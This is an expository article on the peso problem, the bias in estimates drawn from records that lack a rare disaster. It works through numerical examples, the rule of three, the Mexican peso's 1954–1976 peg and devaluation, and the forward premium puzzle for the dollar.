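# The Peso Problem: Inference from Records That Contain No Disaster

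## What a sample without the disaster does to an estimate

The peso problem is an error of inference in economics. It arises when people set prices with a rare event in mind and the event then occurs less often than its probability implies, or never. A researcher who later estimates returns or risks from that record gets them wrong, even if the researcher's arithmetic is faultless and the people who set the prices judged the odds correctly. The name comes from Mexico, where lenders demanded extra interest for years to cover the risk of a devaluation of the peso, which came only in 1976. Economists have since tried the same explanation on puzzles in exchange rates, government bonds, shares and options. An article from the Philadelphia Fed (2000), a regional bank of the US central bank, explains that markets can look flawed when they are not, because prices depend on extreme outcomes that are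 possible but unlikely.

### A position that crashes once in a hundred months

Suppose an investor borrows at the safe interest rate to hold a position that earns, in an ordinary month, an average of 1% more than the loan costs. The standard deviation in ordinary months is 2%, so most of them fall between a loss of 1% and a gain of 3%. Each month also has a 1% chance of a crash, in which the position loses 60%, and the investor knows all of these figures.

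The true average return is 0.99 × 1% − 0.01 × 60%, or 0.39% a month. The true standard deviation is about 6.4%, and the crash accounts for about nine-tenths of the variance. If an investor reinvested everything, the money would grow more slowly than the average return, by only about 0.05% a month over a very long run, because it takes 92 ordinary months to recover from a single 60% loss.

Suppose a researcher who does not know the odds of a crash has 60 months of returns. The chance that none of those months contains a crash is 0.99 to the 60th power, or 55%. Monthly returns in a record without a crash have a mean near 1% and a standard deviation near 2%. The standard error of the mean (the usual measure of how far an estimate may stray by luck) is 2% divided by the square root of 60, or 0.26%. The t-statistic, which is the mean divided by its standard error, is almost 4, and researchers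 customarily take anything above 2 as good evidence that the true mean is not zero. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.5% to 1.5% a month, which excludes the true mean of 0.39%.

Records with crashes in them are no more accurate:

| Crashes in 60 months | Probability | Average monthly return in the record | Distance from the true mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55% | 1.00% | +0.61 |
| 1 | 33% | −0.02% | −0.41 |
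| 2 | 10% | −1.03% | −1.42 |
| 3 or more | 2% | −2.05% or worse | −2.44 or worse |

Ordinary noise moves each of these averages by about a quarter of a percentage point. Their probability-weighted mean is 0.39%, the true mean, so the sample mean is an unbiased estimator. This is little help to someone who has only one record and can see that it contains no disaster. Hardly any five-year record has an average close to the true mean, and the most common kind overstates it by more than half a percentage point a month.

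### The size of the error

The same sum works for any disaster. Let p be its probability, N the average outcome in normal times and D the average outcome when disaster strikes. Someone who knows the odds expects (1 − p)N + pD. In a sample without a disaster the average outcome is simply N. A forecast error is the realised price or return minus the expected one, so the average forecast error in such a sample is

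N − [(1 − p)N + pD] = p(N − D),

the probability of the disaster times the gap between the normal and the disaster outcome. In the example this is 0.01 × 61%, or 0.61% a month, which is the figure in the top row of the table. If disasters do occur, but in a fraction f of the periods, the average error becomes (p − f)(N − D). It is zero only when the sample contains disasters in their true proportion.

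The length of the sample appears nowhere in the formula. Ten clean years give the same error as five.

Economists first worked with this formula in currency markets, where the forecast is a forward rate, the exchange rate that two parties agree today for a currency trade on a later date. If a government pegs its currency at 100 to the dollar, with a 5% chance each year of a devaluation to 150, traders who know these odds and do not mind risk will set the one-year forward rate at 102.5. In every year that the peg holds, the forward rate turns out to be 2.5 too high, and the peg has about a 60% chance of lasting ten years. A researcher who studies only those ten years may mistakenly conclude that the traders forecast badly every year.

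This only appears to conflict with rational expectations, the assumption that people's forecasts use the true probabilities. Under that assumption, forecast errors average zero over a record long enough to contain the disaster about as often as its true probability implies, and ten years of this peg is too short.

Errors can also look predictable. If the probability of a crash in the monthly example varies between 0.5% and 1.5%, the average error in a sample without a crash varies from about 0.3 to about 0.9 percentage points. An interest rate, or anything else that tracks investors' worry about a crash, will then appear to forecast their errors. Maurice Obstfeld built a small model of this kind in *Peso Problems, Bubbles, and Risk in the Empirical Assessment of Exchange-Rate Behavior*. Its traders have rational expectations, yet the errors in their forward rates look predictable and have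 a spread that changes over time, and the forward rates sometimes point in the wrong direction. For example, if the currency floats and the dollar falls from 100 to 99 in a normal year but has a 5% chance of jumping to 150, the expected rate is 101.55. The forward rate then points to a rise in the dollar, even though the dollar falls in every year without that jump.

A missing disaster distorts more than average returns. Evans's 1996 survey, *Peso Problems*, also covers how asset prices relate to fundamentals (the earnings or policies that ought to determine them) and how investors arrive at a premium for risk. As an example of the first, a security might pay 100 in a year, or 40 if disaster comes. At zero interest, buyers who do not mind risk will pay 97 for it when the chance of disaster is 5% and 94 when it is 10%. If no disaster comes, the payment arrives in full both times even though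 the price has dropped by 3, so anyone who compares prices with payments will find a price movement with no apparent cause.

In *Peso problem explanations for term structure anomalies*, Bekaert, Hodrick and Marshall (2001) use Evans's definition: a peso problem arises when the frequencies of different states in a sample differ substantially from the probabilities that held beforehand, and the difference distorts statistical inference. The definition covers samples with too many disasters as well as too few, though nearly all the arguments have been about too few.

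### Why the standard error carries no warning

A researcher computes a standard error from the scatter of the observations. In the record without the disaster, that scatter is 2%, because the disaster contributes nine-tenths of the true variance. Its absence raises the estimated mean and lowers the standard error, and both changes increase the t-statistic.

Until a disaster occurs, a longer sample makes the wrong estimate look more precise. The estimated mean stays near 1%, with an error of 0.61 percentage points, while the standard error shrinks with the square root of the sample length. The t-statistic is about 5.5 after 120 months without a disaster, which happens 30% of the time, and nearly 8 after 240 such months, which happens 9% of the time.

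The conventional formula relies on a theorem that averages approach a bell curve as samples grow large. For a return with rare crashes, a sample is large only if it contains many crashes, and 60 months contain 0.6 of a crash on average. It would take 1,000 months, or 83 years, to expect ten crashes. Even then, the true mean of 0.39% would be just under two correct standard errors from zero, so a researcher with a representative record of that length could barely establish that the position makes money. Bekaert and colleagues suspect that tests on American interest rates have this problem. The large-sample theory that researchers use to judge those tests may have failed, whether or not the economic theory has.

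### What a clean record does rule out

There is a sounder way to use a record with no disaster in it, which is to ask how high the disaster's rate could be before the clean record became implausible. If disasters arrive independently at a constant rate of r a year, then

the chance of T clean years = e^(−rT), and
e^(−rT) = 0.05 when rT = ln 20 ≈ 3, that is, when r ≈ 3/T.

If the disaster rate is above 3/T a year, the chance of seeing no disaster in T years is less than 5%, so T years without one exclude such rates at 95% confidence. Twenty years without a disaster exclude rates higher than about one in seven years, but they don't exclude any lower rate.

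Statisticians call this the rule of three. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* traces it to papers of 1981 and 1983 and explains that it is needed because the standard formula for confidence bounds breaks down when the count is zero. With no events, the estimated probability is zero and the formula gives a standard error of zero, so the researcher appears to have proved that the event cannot happen.

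The same problem arises in medicine. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) wrote *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* for surgeons who were reporting no deaths, or even no complications, in their keyhole operations. If a complication has not occurred in n patients, and n is above 30, the upper limit on its probability is 3/n. A surgeon who has done 100 such operations without cutting a bile duct may still have a long-run rate as high as one in 33 patients.

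For the investor's 60 clean months, the limit is 3/60, or 5% a month, which is five times the true rate. At 5%, the position would lose about 2% a month on average. It breaks even when the crash probability is 1 in 61, or 1.64% a month, and ruling out that rate takes about 181 clean months, a little over fifteen years. After five years, the t-statistic is almost 4 in favour of the position, even though the limit is still too high to rule out an average loss. The limit is the right method to use here because it allows for a crash that the sample does not contain.

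The bound assumes a constant rate and independent trials, and a record from calm years bounds only the rate in calm years. The true rate may lie anywhere below the bound, and may even be zero. Assigning probabilities to the rate itself requires a prior, which states how likely each rate seemed before the record began. If every rate from zero to one seemed equally likely, the upper bound is almost the same, 3/(n + 1). Someone with good reason to think the event is rare or common should use a different prior, which would give a different bound.

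### Probabilities inside prices

Prices also provide information about a disaster that has not happened, since people pay to avoid it. The probability that a price would imply if investors did not mind risk is called the risk-neutral probability. For disasters, it is usually higher than the actual chance of the event, which is called the physical probability.

The investor's position has both. It is held entirely on borrowed money, so if investors did not mind risk, they would bid its expected gain down to zero. The expected gain is zero at a crash probability of 1.64%, so this is the risk-neutral probability, while the physical probability is 1%. The two differ because these investors behave as if a dollar in a crash month were worth 1.65 dollars in an ordinary one. The extra expected return they require for bearing the risk is called a risk premium, and here it is the 0.39% a month that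 the position earns on average.

Of the 1% a month in the clean record, 0.61 percentage points come from the missing crash and 0.39 from the risk premium. A researcher who sees only the 1% cannot separate the two without knowing the crash probability. The price doesn't reveal the split either, because investors who were indifferent to risk and believed the chance of a crash was 1.64% would set the same price.

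### Four readings of the same error

When a forward rate or other forecast misses in the same direction year after year, one possible explanation is a rare event missing from the sample, and another is a risk premium. A longer record, with disasters at their true frequency, would remove the part of the error caused by the missing event but not the part caused by the premium. Such a record may not exist for another century.

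Learning is harder to tell apart from a peso problem. With learning, the relevant change has already happened, and people need time to be convinced of it. Bekaert and colleagues mention this as an alternative reason why tests that assume rational expectations may mislead. If a reform ended the crash risk on the day the record began, and investors gave even odds that it had worked, they would allow for a crash probability of 0.5% a month, and their forecasts would be about 0.31 percentage points too low. Sixty months without a crash are less than twice as likely if the reform succeeded as if it failed, so after five years, investors who updated perfectly should still put the chance of failure at 35%. Their forecasts would still be 0.22 points too low. Errors that shrink over time are a sign of learning, but these would shrink too slowly to be detected through the noise.

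Forecast errors can also come from plain mistakes. The best evidence for these comes from surveys, since a forecaster who answers a questionnaire has no position to protect and needs no risk premium. *Why the Rational Expectations Hypothesis Does Not Characterize Rational Expectations*, an essay on forecasting in real markets, cites a large body of work on such data, including the Survey of Professional Forecasters, a regular poll of economists in the United States. The errors are biased and correlate with information available to the forecasters. A risk premium can't explain these errors. The bias and correlation alone don't rule out a missing event, which also produces biased and predictable errors, but it would be strange if one absent disaster explained every misjudged quarter of growth and inflation.

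Obstfeld's paper adds bubbles to the possible explanations, and researchers with good data have still been unable to choose among them. In *Peso Problems and Heterogeneous Trading* (1992), Evans and Lewis studied excess returns (returns above those on a safe alternative) in currencies and bonds. Theory usually allows only temporary disturbances in these returns, but they found some permanent ones. Either a peso problem or a group of traders with mistaken expectations could explain the finding, and Evans and Lewis could not tell which did. A peso explanation therefore needs some support from outside the record it explains. Otherwise anyone can defend any theory of rational markets by assuming a disaster of the right size that has not happened yet.

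### Known odds and unknown odds

In every example so far, the market participants know the odds and only the researcher is misled. The peso problem is therefore a defence of markets, because the allowance in the price was correct and the sample misrepresents it. If nobody knows the odds of an event, no forecast contains the correct p, and there is no reason to think that the price contains the right allowance, or any allowance. The formula p(N − D) still describes how far a clean sample lies from the truth, but this gap no longer implies that the market priced the risk correctly. The 3/T bound still holds, since it does not depend on what people believe.

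Nassim Nicholas Taleb, a former options trader, popularised the term "black swan" for a rare event of enormous consequence that people had not thought to expect. In *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails*, Taleb (2020) complains that economists confuse this with the peso problem. He is responding to Andrew Lo, a financial economist who had called the black-swan view unhelpful because it suggests "a state of hopeless ignorance". Taleb argues that researchers say "peso problem" or "outlier" to show that they have heard of extreme events, and then leave those events out of the analysis. He would instead build the analysis around the extremes, as regulators of aircraft and medicines do.

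Kurtosis, a standard measure of the weight of extreme observations in a set of data, can depend largely on a single day. Taleb finds that one day, the crash of 1987, accounts for roughly 80% of the kurtosis in about 56 years of American share prices. For silver, one day in 46 years accounts for 94%. If returns followed a bell curve, the largest of 10,000 days would account for about 0.8%. A researcher whose data stopped just before such a day would have estimated a much lower kurtosis.

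Taleb's complaint is partly unfair to the peso literature. His footnote calls the peso problem the discovery of an outlier in the money supply, but Evans and Bekaert and colleagues use the term differently, and their work is entirely about the missing event. His criticism of the numbers that go into such models is stronger. The investor's crash arrives at a constant average rate and always costs 60%. Taleb objects that no one can calibrate such jumps until after they have happened, and that they are too mild. If large losses follow a power law, the probability of exceeding a given loss is inversely proportional to that loss raised to a fixed power, and there is no typical disaster. The average loss beyond a high threshold is then a fixed multiple of the threshold, one and a half times if the power is 3 and three times if it is 1.5. Anyone who defines a disaster as "a loss of at least 20%"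 and sets D at that threshold will understate the error in a clean sample by almost the same factor. The multiple is capped for an investor who owns shares outright, because they can lose no more than the whole stake, but not for someone who has sold insurance against a crash.

Evans himself had noted that peso-problem explanations are hard to calibrate, because a peso problem exists only where there are too few data to estimate the true distribution. To address this, Bekaert and colleagues pooled short-term interest rates from seven developed countries and assumed that all seven came from the same long-run distribution. They could then treat a spell of very high rates in Italy or Australia as something that could have happened in the United States. They concede that this assumption seems strong. The approach also requires that the disaster has occurred in at least one of the countries in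 the pool.

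## The Mexican peso, 1954 to 1976

The peso problem is named after a case in which the missing event eventually happened. In April 1954 the Mexican government fixed the peso at 8 US cents, or 12.50 pesos to the dollar, and kept it there for more than 22 years. On 31 August 1976 it let the peso float, and the currency fell to about 5 cents, or 20 pesos to the dollar.

Investors had allowed for a fall in the peso well before it came. In the early 1970s, peso deposits in Mexican banks paid more interest than comparable dollar deposits in the United States, even though savers had been able to change pesos into dollars at the same rate since 1954. A market in currency futures, which are standardized forward contracts traded on an exchange, opened in Chicago on 16 May 1972, as its first chairman, Leo Melamed, recounts in *Evolution of the International Monetary Market* (1988). The peso was among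 the first seven currencies on offer, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Historical Research* (2009). Pesos for later delivery sold there for less than the fixed rate of 8 cents.

Many people traded at these prices. *Eficiencia en futuros y opciones*, a Mexican thesis on the contract, ranks it among the most active in the world in 1973, 1975 and 1976. There were also visible reasons to worry about the peso. During a scare in September 1975, banks almost stopped trading forward pesos with one another, while the Chicago market stayed open. In early April 1976, with inflation rising and capital leaving the country, the deputy director of the Bank of Mexico asked the US Federal Reserve for the full $360 million then available, according to the National Security Archive, which publishes declassified documents.

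### How far the peso fell

A move from 8 cents to 5 cents is a fall of 37.5%. Many accounts give the figure as 46%, probably because economists often measure currency movements in natural logarithms, which make a rise and a fall between the same two rates equal in size. The natural logarithm of 8/5 is 0.47, so the peso fell by 47% in logs, or by 46% if it stopped just above 5 cents.

A 46% fall in the ordinary sense would have taken the peso to 4.3 cents. The peso settled close to that level in 1977, at nearly 23 to the dollar, but the match seems to be a coincidence. In pesos, the price of a dollar initially rose by 60%, from 12.50 to 20.

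### The discount before and after the float

Suppose pesos for delivery in a year cost 7.78 cents each, 2.7% less than pesos today. If the government holds the exchange rate, the buyer receives pesos worth 8 cents and gains about 2.8%. The government held the rate until August 1976, so up to then buyers profited every time. In an efficient market, where prices reflect the available information, traders should have bid the price up until the profit disappeared. The discount persisted, so traders appeared to be ignoring two decades of evidence.

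Kenneth Rogoff, then a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, tested this formally in his thesis, *Essays on expectations and exchange rate volatility* (1980), using peso futures from June 1974 to June 1976. The hypothesis was that a futures price is a fair forecast, too high about as often as it is too low, so that nobody can profit by predicting which way it will move. Rogoff rejected it. This result was almost inevitable, because a futures price must equal the current exchange rate on the day the contract falls due. While that rate stayed at 8 cents, any contract that started at a discount had to rise predictably.

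Rogoff's sample ended two months before the float. With a steady discount of 2.7% a year, a buyer of pesos would have gained about 0.2% a month over the two-year sample. Three more months of data would have included a single loss of more than 37%, turning the average gain into a loss of about 1.2% a month. A researcher using the longer sample would have asked why the discount had been so small.

An investor's results depended just as much on the starting date. Someone who bought pesos at this discount for four years from the summer of 1972, and still held them when the peso floated, would have ended about 30% behind someone who kept dollars. Nobody knows whether the same discount was available from 1954. If it was, an investor who began then would have ended about 14% ahead, even after the devaluation.

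### Why the standard tests fail

In *The ‘peso problem’ in testing the efficiency of forward exchange markets* (1980), William Krasker made the general argument that the usual tests of the forward market are not always valid when there is a small probability of an event that would greatly change the exchange rate. His example was the market in marks and pounds during the German hyperinflation of the early 1920s. Earlier researchers had judged that market inefficient.

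The mark was already collapsing, so the obvious candidate for the rare event is a reform that would stop the collapse. Suppose the mark loses half its value in an ordinary month, but there is a 10% chance that the government will end the inflation and hold the mark steady. A mark worth 100 today then has an expected value next month of 0.9 × 50 + 0.1 × 100, or 55. Traders who set the forward price at 55 will overvalue the mark every month until the reform. Germany introduced a new currency in November 1923, and one standard data set for these tests ends that August, before the reform.

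Krasker showed that researchers can sometimes construct another test that is valid in such conditions. His test reversed the earlier finding of inefficiency, but it did not show whether traders had judged the odds of a reform correctly.

José Saúl Lizondo worked the argument out for the peso in two publications of 1983, *Foreign exchange futures prices under fixed exchange rates* and *Interest Differential and Covered Arbitrage*. Let S0 be the fixed exchange rate, S1 the rate after a devaluation, and p the probability that the devaluation comes before the contract falls due. If investors do not mind risk and know both p and S1, the forward rate equals the expected rate:

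(1 − p)S0 + pS1.

Lizondo counts in pesos per dollar, so S1 is the higher number. As long as the government holds the rate, the forward rate is too high by p(S1 − S0), which is the bias in any sample that contains no devaluation. When the devaluation comes, the forward rate is too low by (1 − p)(S1 − S0). With rates of 12.50 and 20 and a probability of 6%, the forward rate is 0.45 pesos too high in every quiet year and 7.05 pesos too low in the year of the devaluation, so it takes almost sixteen quiet years to offset the error from one devaluation.

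The errors should also persist from one month to the next. The probability of a devaluation depends on conditions that change slowly, such as the central bank's reserves and political stability. If traders were worried last month and nothing happened, they will probably be worried this month too, and their forecasts will err in the same direction if nothing happens again. Under a standard test, this pattern counts as evidence that traders fail to learn from their mistakes, even though their forecasts may have been reasonable each month.

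Lizondo found the same pattern soon after the float. The peso was fairly stable from March 1977 but still sold at a discount for future delivery. In 43 monthly observations from May 1977 to December 1980, the forward rate proved too low only twice. On average it was too high by 0.196 pesos, and the correlation between one month's error and the next was 0.73. At nearly 23 pesos to the dollar, the average error was about 0.9% a month. If traders feared another 60% rise in the price of the dollar, this implies a devaluation probability of about 1.4% a month, which gives a 54% chance of 43 months without a devaluation. A researcher who had just watched the peso float could therefore quite easily have collected another misleading sample before the next big devaluation, in 1982.

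Lizondo's data also give reason to doubt that deposit rates measured what investors expected. Officials set the interest rate on peso deposits, so it could not rise freely when investors feared a devaluation. Forecasts based on deposit rates overstated the exchange rate by only 0.027 pesos a month on average, about a seventh of the error in the forward rate. If officials also partly determined the earlier gap in deposit rates, that gap is weaker evidence of what investors feared than the discount in Chicago.

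Some of a forward discount may have nothing to do with the odds of a devaluation. Lizondo compared the forward discount with the gap in interest rates from July 1979 to December 1980. The two should match if investors can move money freely between the two currencies. Trading costs explained only a small part of the mismatch, and he also examined obstacles to forward transactions and the tax on exchange gains.

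### The probability in the discount

Lizondo's formula can also be used to infer a probability from a price. If investors are risk-neutral, the discount equals the probability of a devaluation times its size. A one-year discount of 2.7% and a fall of 46% or 47% in logs therefore imply a probability of just under 6% a year.

If the chance of devaluation is 6% a year, a peg lasts 22 years about a quarter of the time (0.94 to the 22nd power is 0.26), so neither the peg's long life nor its end would be surprising. By the rule of three, 22 years without a devaluation rule out only annual probabilities above about 14%, and ruling out 6% would have taken about fifty years. Even the whole history of the peg gave critics of the discount too little evidence, and Rogoff's sample covered only two years. A two-year sample has an 88% chance of containing no devaluation, so a test of this kind would reject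 efficiency most of the time even if the market were perfectly efficient.

All of this depends on what investors feared and on how much they disliked the risk. If they demanded an extra one percentage point a year for holding pesos, only 1.7 points of the discount would represent expected losses. If they expected the peso to drop to 6.5 cents, a fall of 20% in logs, they must have thought a devaluation much more likely. The discount is the same 2.7% in every row of this table:

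| Fall that investors expected (in logs) | Risk premium per year | Implied probability per year | Chance that the rate holds for 22 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 47% | none | 5.7% | 27% |
| 47% | 1 point | 3.6% | 44% |
| 20% | none | 13.5% | 4% |
| 20% | 1 point | 8.5% | 14% |

The third row is hard to believe for the whole life of the peg, though it may describe a bad year such as 1976. The other three are all plausible, and the discount is not enough to tell which is right. The size of the peso's actual fall is not enough either, because investors in 1973 may have had a smaller devaluation in mind.

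The implied probability also depends on the choice of units. With exchange rates in dollars per peso, the fall is 37.5% and the implied probability is 7.2%. In pesos per dollar, the forward rate is 12.85, the feared rate is 20, and the implied probability is 4.6%. The difference comes from the Siegel paradox, which is that a forward rate that equals the expected rate in one currency cannot do so in the other. Lizondo mentions the paradox and adds that economists think it has no practical importance. That is reasonable for the small monthly movements of most currencies, but here switching from pesos per dollar to dollars per peso raises the implied probability by more than half.

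Economists can use futures prices for several dates to estimate more than a single average probability of devaluation. Blanco (1986), in *The Term Structure of the Futures Exchange Rates*, modelled contracts three, six and nine months ahead under a fixed exchange rate and applied the model to Chicago prices from 1973 to 1981. He called the results encouraging because the model explained a significant part of the variation in those prices. This supports the peso explanation better than a discount alone, since traders who were simply prejudiced against the peso could also produce a discount, but their prices would not have to follow the model.

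### Where the name came from

Many accounts credit the term "peso problem" to the economist Milton Friedman. In the usual story, he noticed the high interest on peso deposits in the early 1970s and attributed it to fear of a devaluation. He may well have done so, but people repeat the story without citing a text in which he uses the term, so the attribution is unproven.

There is good evidence that Friedman took an interest in currency futures. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange commissioned a paper from him in 1971, and Melamed quotes its argument that foreign trade and investment needed a broad, deep futures market in currencies. Friedman's papers are of little help on the peso. Edwards (2020), in *Milton Friedman and Exchange Rates in Developing Countries*, reports that the archive holds 46 of his works on flexible exchange rates, only a few of which concern poorer countries. Edwards's examples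 are India, Israel, Yugoslavia, Brazil and Chile. Mexico's absence from this list proves little, since Friedman could have coined the phrase "peso problem" in a seminar.

The written record of the peso problem begins with an unpublished paper on expectations in the foreign exchange market, which Rogoff wrote at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 1977. The title of Krasker's article, published in April 1980, has "peso problem" in quotation marks, which suggests that economists already knew the phrase.

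Lothian, Pownall and Koedijk (2013), in *I discovered the peso problem*, credit the idea to Irving Fisher, an American economist who was writing about interest and exchange rates in the 1890s. Campbell, Koedijk and colleagues (2007), in *Irving Fisher and the UIP Puzzle*, describe two of his cases. In the first, the gap in yield between American bonds payable in gold and those payable in paper dollars widened from 0.3 percentage points in 1893 to 1.1 in 1896. During those years a political movement campaigned for the free coinage of silver, which investors feared would reduce the dollar's value. The Democrats adopted the proposal in July 1896 and lost the election that November.

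Fisher's other case was the Indian rupee, which reached its legal value in gold in 1898 and kept it. Investors still demanded higher interest on rupee bonds for two or three years. Fisher attributed this to the public's refusal to trust the new rate until experience had proved it stable. Campbell and colleagues call the case a peso problem, but Fisher's explanation is closer to learning.

### What one devaluation can prove

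The float of 1976 makes it hard to argue that the discount reflected a groundless fear, or that economists had invented a disaster to justify it. Investors had demanded compensation for a possible devaluation, there were signs of trouble beforehand, and the devaluation was large enough to wipe out many years of gains.

Concluding that the market had the probability right is a much bigger step. If devaluations arrive at a constant rate, a single wait of 22 years and four months is compatible, at 95% confidence, with any rate from about one every 900 years to one every six years. The history of the peg fits a rate of 3% a year almost as well as 6%. A rate of 12% fits about half as well, which is weak evidence against it. Investors could therefore have overestimated or underestimated the danger by a factor of two, and the devaluation would not have clearly shown the error.

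The choice of example also involves a selection effect, since economists remember the peso because the devaluation came. If Mexico had held the rate for another twenty years, investors could have been just as right about the odds in 1974, but textbooks might have described the same discount as irrational fear. The outcome that Fisher's investors feared in 1896 did not happen, so the argument that they behaved sensibly has to rest on how close the silver campaign came to winning.

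Later Mexican history provides more devaluations but makes a constant yearly risk less plausible. According to the Cato Institute, a Washington think tank, the peso lost value in four successive presidential election years, 1976, 1982, 1988 and 1994. Mexico elects a president every six years, so if all the risk had fallen in election years, an average of 6% a year would have meant a probability of about 31% in each of them. At those odds, the fixed exchange rate had about a one-in-three chance of holding through the elections of 1958, 1964 and 1970, as it did. A fairly priced contract due in 1975 would then have carried no discount, and one that ran through the summer of 1976 would have carried a discount far larger than 2.7%.

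## Expected policy changes in the dollar and in United States interest rates

Mexico abandoned its fixed exchange rate in 1976. The dollar has floated since 1973 and has no official rate to abandon, so economists who applied the peso argument to it used changes of policy as the rare event. These can happen many times and in both directions. In an example from Obstfeld's *Peso Problems, Bubbles, and Risk in the Empirical Assessment of Exchange-Rate Behavior*, a US Treasury Secretary announces that the dollar is too strong, and traders expect monetary policy to push it down. If policy doesn't change, they will underestimate the dollar's value month after month until they stop believing the announcement.

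### The forward premium puzzle

The forward premium is the percentage by which the forward price of a foreign currency exceeds today's price. It is almost equal to the gap between the two countries' interest rates. If dollar deposits pay 5% and yen deposits pay 2%, yen for delivery in a year must cost about 3% more than yen today, or traders could borrow in one currency, lend in the other and lock in a profit. To see whether the premium is a good forecast, researchers estimate the regression

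change in the exchange rate = a + b × forward premium + error.

If traders have rational expectations and do not mind risk, the premium is their forecast of the change, and the slope b should be 1. Economists call this condition uncovered interest parity. Obstfeld's estimates for the dollar, from monthly data for February 1975 to January 1985, are typical of what researchers have found:

| Currency against the dollar | Slope | Standard error | Standard errors below 1 | Standard errors below 0 |
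|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yen | −2.19 | 0.99 | 3.2 | 2.2 |
| Mark | −1.78 | 1.57 | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| Pound | −1.48 | 0.88 | 2.8 | 1.7 |
| French franc | −0.48 | 0.77 | 1.9 | 0.6 |

When dollar interest rates rose by one percentage point relative to yen rates, theory predicted that the yen would gain an extra 1% a year, but it lost about 2.2% instead. All four slopes have the wrong sign, though only the yen's is clearly below zero. The premium explains at most 3% of the variation in any of these currencies, so it is a poor forecast even with its sign reversed.

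A negative slope may come from a risk premium that varies a great deal, from systematic forecast errors, or from faulty measurement, according to *On biases in the measurement of foreign exchange risk premiums*. The first of these goes back to the economist Eugene Fama, who in 1984 split the forward premium into the expected change in the currency, E, and a risk premium, P. If expectations are rational, the slope in a large sample is

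b = [var(E) + cov(E, P)] / var(E + P).

This is negative only if E and P move in opposite directions and their covariance is larger in size than the variance of E. A covariance can't exceed the product of the two standard deviations, so P, the compensation for risk, must vary more than E, the expected movement of the currency. *Do Long-Term Swings in the Dollar Affect Estimates of the Risk Premia?* (Evans and Lewis, 1995) points out that standard theories of risk do not easily produce this result. That difficulty is the main reason economists looked for forecast errors that rational traders might make.

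### A threat that fades

In Obstfeld's model, the money supply has a fixed probability each month of jumping permanently, which would lower the value of the currency. Each month without a jump reduces its likely size by a constant fraction, on average. While traders fear the jump, the currency is weaker than it would otherwise be and pays higher interest, and as the fear fades, the currency recovers. A sample without the jump therefore contains a currency that pays high interest and rises, which is the pattern found in the regressions.

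Obstfeld's equations imply that the slope in such a sample is −λ(1 − ρ), where λ measures how strongly today's exchange rate responds to the change traders expect next month, and ρ is the fraction of the threat that carries over from one month to the next. With λ = 14 and ρ = 0.86, the slope is about −2, close to the estimate for the yen. The probability of the jump cancels out, so an unlikely threat produces the same slope as a likely one, although the unlikely threat moves interest rates less.

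Obstfeld did not fit the model to data, so it shows that rational traders can generate a slope of the right sign, but not how much of the actual bias arose this way. The model also relies on a jump that can happen only once and never happens in the sample, which is hard to accept for a currency that has gone through several large rises and falls.

### Forecasts that average over two regimes

A regime-switching model allows the event to recur. In *Long Swings in the Exchange Rate*, Charles Engel and James Hamilton model the dollar as drifting up for one long period and then down for another. One of their rising regimes lasted from about March 1981 to February 1985. They reject the usual view that the dollar follows a random walk, in which past movements don't help predict the next one, and their model forecasts better than a random walk.

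Suppose the dollar rises by an average of 1% a month in one regime and falls by an average of 1% a month in the other, with a standard deviation of 3% in both. Each month, the regime has a 5% chance of switching. Traders can't observe the regime directly, so they must infer it from the dollar's movements.

1. Traders start with a belief, say an 80% probability that the dollar is in the rising regime.
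2. They allow for a switch. The probability that next month belongs to the rising regime is 0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.05, or 77%.
3. They average the two forecasts: 0.77 × 1% − 0.23 × 1%, or a rise of 0.54%.
4. They revise the belief when they see the result. A rise of exactly 1% is 1.25 times as likely in the rising regime as in the falling one, so the probability goes from 77% to 81%.

If the dollar keeps rising by exactly 1% a month, traders' confidence levels off at about 83%, because each month's evidence only offsets the chance of a new switch. They then forecast a rise of about 0.60% each month, which is 0.40 percentage points too low, for as long as the regime lasts. If the regime then changes and the dollar falls by 1% a month, traders still forecast a rise for the first five months, and their forecasts stay too high until the next switch.

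A record that contains several switches can therefore still consist of long runs of errors in one direction. Over a very long record, successive errors would be uncorrelated because chance setbacks offset these runs. For example, a bad month in the middle of a rising regime makes traders too pessimistic, so the next error tends to have the opposite sign. A ten-year record should contain about six switches but has a 14% chance of containing three or fewer. With so few switches, the runs tend to outweigh the reversals and the errors are serially correlated on average, although noise of 3% a month makes the correlation hard to see.

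In the example, the error jumps from +0.40 to −1.60 percentage points when the dollar starts to fall. It then shrinks gradually towards −0.40 and stays negative until the next switch. Someone who assumes that errors average zero may mistake this long run of negative errors for a lasting change in the risk premium. Evans and Lewis use the mark, yen and pound from 1975 to 1988 to show that expected regime switches can make the premium appear to contain a permanent disturbance when it does not, and can also bias inferences about it. Their result supplies a mechanism for the puzzle but does not estimate how much of the puzzle that mechanism explains.

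### How much of the dollar's bias

Two other studies did estimate that share. From 1980 to 1985 the dollar was persistently stronger than forward rates had implied. The first study, *Changing Beliefs and Systematic Rational Forecast Errors with Evidence from Foreign Exchange* (Lewis, 1989), traces part of the error to a change that had already happened. In the autumn of 1981 Americans began to hold more money than their past behaviour predicted. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, did not immediately supply enough money to meet the extra demand, which would have strengthened the dollar. Lewis asked how large the forecast errors would be if traders took time to learn that the change was real.

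She estimated the behaviour of money demand before and after October 1981 and assumed that traders used Bayes' rule to judge whether it had changed. She also assumed that they had almost finished learning by mid-1984, when they still gave the old behaviour a probability of 0.1% or 1%, and worked backwards to find their earlier beliefs. In the 0.1% case, traders gave the new behaviour a probability of only 8% in December 1982. That probability rose to 55% in February 1983, fell to 11% in April and reached 97% in August.

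The forecasts implied by these beliefs understate the dollar by an average of 0.42 to 0.77 percentage points a month. The forward market's average error was 0.95 against the mark and 1.08 against the pound. Learning accounts for between two-fifths and four-fifths of the error, which Lewis summarises as about half. The range comes mostly from the sensitivity of the exchange rate to expectations, for which she used values of 0.8 and 14. With values of 24 to 26, the model would explain all of the average error against the mark, so the result depends heavily on a number that no one has established precisely.

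She also tried a version in which traders had to learn both whether the change had happened and how large it was. At the low sensitivity, this version's errors were of similar size, but their correlation with the actual errors against the mark was near zero or negative. This matters because it is easier for a model to match an average by luck than to match the months in which the errors occurred.

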